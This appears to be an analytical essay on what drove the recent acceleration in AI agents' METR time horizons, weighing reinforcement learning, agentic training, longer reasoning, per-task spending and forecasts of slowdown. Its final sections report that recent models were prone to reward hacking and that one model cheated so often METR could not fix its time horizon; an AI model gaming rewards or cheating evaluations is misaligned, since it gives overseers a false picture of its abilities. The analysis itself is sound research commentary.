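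SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, argues that better reasoning produces better agents, because a model that can plan and stay coherent for longer can also use search and Python well. If that is right, agentic training need not be counted as a separate cause. The DeepSeek results are hard to reconcile with this view, since R1 reasoned at length but was still a poor agent.

### Longer reasoning on each task

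The compute a model uses on a task grows with the number of tokens it writes. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on multiplies the output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

Accuracy rises at a fairly regular rate with the extra tokens. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using 100 times as much compute per question typically raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to about 80%. Ord also stresses that the two causes depend on each other. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a very long chain of thought, and most of the benefit comes only when the model is given enough compute to reason at that length each time it runs.

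### What each cause predicts

The accounts overlap, but taken separately they lead to different expectations.

| | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Agentic training | Longer reasoning per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| When growth should speed up | with o1-preview, or earlier if developers used it before then | when developers began training on tool use, whether or not the model reasons at length | with o1-preview |
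| Tasks that should gain most | maths and programming puzzles | software work of many steps | problems that reward more thought |
| Effect of removing the chain of thought | part of the gain survives | most of the gain survives | the gain disappears |
| Later growth | slows when this training takes a large share of all training compute | same, unless better tasks make up for it | continues while users or developers will pay more per task |

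The timing suggests that longer reasoning wasn't the only cause. Epoch AI's estimated break in the trend falls in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lengthened METR's record time horizon by June, three months before o1-preview was released. o1-preview also had a shorter horizon than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. Developers could have started reinforcement learning on code or tool use earlier, when it would have been less visible than long chains of thought, but the published record doesn't show how much of it any developer did in early 2024.

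Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models across its collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models scored essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than five percentage points better on most of the others. The gains were large on a mock AIME math exam and almost absent on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI thinks the gains differ partly because some tasks are easier to check than others.

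Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. They also beat other models on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers with no obvious way for a program to check them. OpenAI's o1 and two versions of its small o3-mini outscored the company's GPT-4.5, a model that is known for its writing and was probably trained with more compute.

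### Models that share a base

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from holds pre-training fixed, which a trend line can't do. The clearest such pair in METR's evaluations is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. On a suite of 76 tasks, R1 had a time horizon slightly above 35 minutes and V3 slightly under 33, a difference of about a twelfth of a doubling. The result surprised METR. By comparison, the time horizon on TH1 rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o to 22 for o1-preview, or one and a quarter doublings.

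Even the small gap between V3 and R1 may be noise. METR's earlier report on V3 used 83 tasks and estimated its time horizon at slightly above 30 minutes, so changing a few tasks moved V3's figure by about as much as the gap between the two models.

R1 gained much more on other tests. METR quotes DeepSeek's figures, in which R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and by 38 on Codeforces, both of which use short contest problems. R1 gained seven points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects, and only three on a code-editing benchmark. DeepSeek trained R1 on questions with one checkable answer, and the gains are concentrated on tests of that form.

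V3 and R1 don't give a clean comparison of models with and without reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1-style model, so V3 already had some of the benefit of that training. METR's scaffold may also have narrowed the gap. Before every action, it made the model write a plan, propose six commands and score each of them twice, which gave V3 a kind of deliberation without any reasoning training. The scaffold also dropped R1's earlier chains of thought from the conversation history to save space. This helped R1 on METR's development tasks, but it meant R1 couldn't look back at its own reasoning.

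In early 2025, R1 also did much worse on METR's tasks than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 produced long chains of thought but apparently had little training as an agent, while Sonnet had no reasoning training. METR's tests can't identify what Anthropic did differently, but they suggest that long reasoning by itself adds little to a time horizon when a model uses tools poorly.

Epoch AI studied two other likely pairs of base and reasoning models, GPT-4o with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a developer's older models against their pre-training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times what the base model had used. Across benchmarks and models, the estimates ranged from one to 100 times, with a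 central value near ten.

That is a large one-off gain. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 20 months. The gain is equivalent to less than 20 months of ordinary progress, because the old trend also drew on better algorithms. By November 2025 the frontier on TH1.1 was 1.8 doublings above where the old pace from GPT-4 would have put it, or about a year ahead. A single jump of the size Epoch AI estimates could account for that lead without a lasting change in pace. But its estimates come from science questions and maths problems, where reasoning helps most. Its pairings of reasoning models with base models are also guesses, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said exactly which base model it used.

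### Removing the chain of thought

If longer reasoning explains the gains, they should shrink when a model answers without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough test because users can turn off its extended reasoning. Epoch AI found that the model then kept roughly half of its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally.

In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), Ord argues that turning off extended reasoning doesn't fully remove the effect of longer output. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training comes from length. He plotted the model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used and measured how far the older model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement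 comes from writing more.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord grants that the last row is exaggerated, because he drew a straight line through scores close to zero, where accuracy can't keep falling at a constant rate. A curve would attribute a larger share to training, though still much less than half. His method also assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the base of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the base model in between, the share due to reinforcement learning would be smaller.

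These shares may not carry over to METR's time horizons, because all three benchmarks consist of single questions. An agent without a hidden chain of thought can still write notes and plans between its commands, so switching the reasoning off takes away less in a long software task than in an exam question. R1's horizon also barely differed from V3's, despite R1's much longer reasoning. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026), an observational study of coding assistants, examines work closer to METR's tasks. It found that more reasoning effort made code more likely to work the first time, whereas extra tools did not. However, the study compares ways of running a finished model, so it provides little evidence about what training contributed.

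### Whether rising spending produced the trend

Longer reasoning costs money on every task, so part of any acceleration it produces could come from higher spending. If each new frontier model used several times more compute per task than the last, METR's chart would show the combined effect of better models and bigger budgets. Ord has argued that there is moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially.

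A post on Redwood Research's blog used METR's data to argue that the growth in time horizons did not come from rising costs relative to human labor. For each frontier model, the author compared the AI agent's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task, at the task length where the model succeeds half the time. The ratio of agent cost to human cost had not increased from one model to the next. The author then capped what an agent could spend on any task at a fixed fraction of the human cost. If a programmer costs $75 an hour, a four-hour task costs $300, and a cap of 1/32 leaves the agent a little over $9. Even under that cap, time horizons doubled about every three months.

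This is good evidence that the fast trend didn't depend on agents becoming more expensive relative to people. But it doesn't show how much reasoning the agents did, because if tokens became cheaper, developers could give each new model a longer chain of thought without raising the cost ratio.

### How long a cheap scale-up could last

The most detailed argument that the fast pace is temporary is based on how little developers initially spent on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, an early 2025 article, estimated that the reinforcement-learning phase of R1 cost about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training one model. If performance kept improving with compute, companies could scale up this phase many times before it added much to their budgets. Ege Erdil, a researcher who wrote for Epoch AI, predicted on this basis that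 AI progress would speed up in 2025.

The starting point may have been even lower. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, used an estimate of two trillion tokens for R1's reinforcement learning, which would put that training at about 20% of the cost of pre-training V3. Multiplying out DeepSeek's published settings gives at most about 0.2 trillion tokens for R1-Zero. R1 went through further stages, but a share nearer 2% fits those settings better.

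Ord's arithmetic shows why a boost that takes so little compute has to end. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning starts at 0.01.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | from 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| from 0.1 to 1 | from 1.1 to 2 | 82% |
| from 1 to 10 | from 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |

The first two tenfold steps are affordable, but the third requires a training run five and a half times as large. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reinforcement learning. If so, that step would resemble the first row of the table. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

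Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns once it takes a lot of compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more reasoning per question raised it from about 20% to 80%. He infers that ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about as much as three times more reasoning. Each jump between GPT generations took about 100 times more pre-training, and he estimates that an equal gain would take around a million times more reinforcement learning.

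These slopes rest on limited data. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its horizontal axis, so Ord had to infer the scale, and it covers one maths competition rather than long software tasks. Public studies also use far less compute than companies use in private. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time in what they call the first large-scale systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales. The 200,000 processors on which xAI trained Grok 4 would take about two hours to do that much computing. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to the relation between compute and performance.

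Epoch AI reached a milder version of the same conclusion. If the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run short of suitable problems sooner, or that much of the progress might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed.

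The January 2026 LessWrong post that put growth at ten times a year used this argument to forecast that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. Two years at three and a half months per doubling would still leave horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, a lead of roughly two years. Under the readings set out at the start, this would be a level shift spread over two years.

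The slowdown has not appeared so far. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both measured in the first half of 2026, were on or near the faster trend. Epoch AI's index of the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, and Anthropic's own scores rose faster than before.

The simplest compute explanation fits this record poorly. If time horizons depended only on the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, they would have grown much more slowly once the limit was reached. Compute growth would have fallen from tenfold every four months (three factors of ten a year) to fourfold a year (0.6 factors of ten), so doublings would have taken about 20 months instead of four. Either the leading companies had not reached the limit by early 2026, or other factors were also driving the horizons. Mythos's larger training run and AI assistance in research are two candidates.

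Ord's expectations have shifted slightly. In October 2025 he thought that one more tenfold increase would be the end of cheap scaling. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from 2026, he again saw about a tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning matched pre-training, but allowed another tenfold beyond that because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a run that large. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He also said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending per task, which wouldn't contradict his argument about cost. The Redwood Research method, which caps spending per task, would therefore test his forecast better than METR's chart.

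### A forecast of two speeds

If reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, progress should be faster on such tasks than on others. On this reasoning, a METR staff member forecast in April 2025, just after METR measured o3, that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks like those in HCAST and RE-Bench, and every seven months on more realistic work.

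The forecaster's reasons were partly personal. The gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and what they could do in METR's own code seemed to be growing. A four-month doubling was also faster than progress in most other fields. Recent models were prone to reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task), which suggested that reinforcement learning was teaching some behaviour that was no use in real work. The forecaster expected the pattern to break eventually, once companies learned to apply reinforcement learning to realistic tasks or its returns diminished, but wouldn't say when.

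For well-defined tasks, the forecast was slightly too fast for 2025 and about right by early 2026. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled every 158 days (a little over five months) from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every 115 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster's extrapolation to 16 hours by spring 2026 also held up, since METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. But METR's corrections to the Opus 4.6 estimate would remove much of the evidence for fast growth after o3.

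The seven-month half is harder to judge, because nobody has measured the same realistic tasks since April 2025. The closest data are OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks. They imply a doubling time of about five months for the 50% horizon and 19 months for the 80% horizon, and seven months lies between the two.

Companies have meanwhile been working on the condition the forecaster named. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a solution is a written proof rather than a number, included general techniques for training on tasks that are hard to verify. If such methods work well outside mathematics, performance on realistic tasks should start to catch up with performance on well-defined ones. Reward hacking also remains a concern. By June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.
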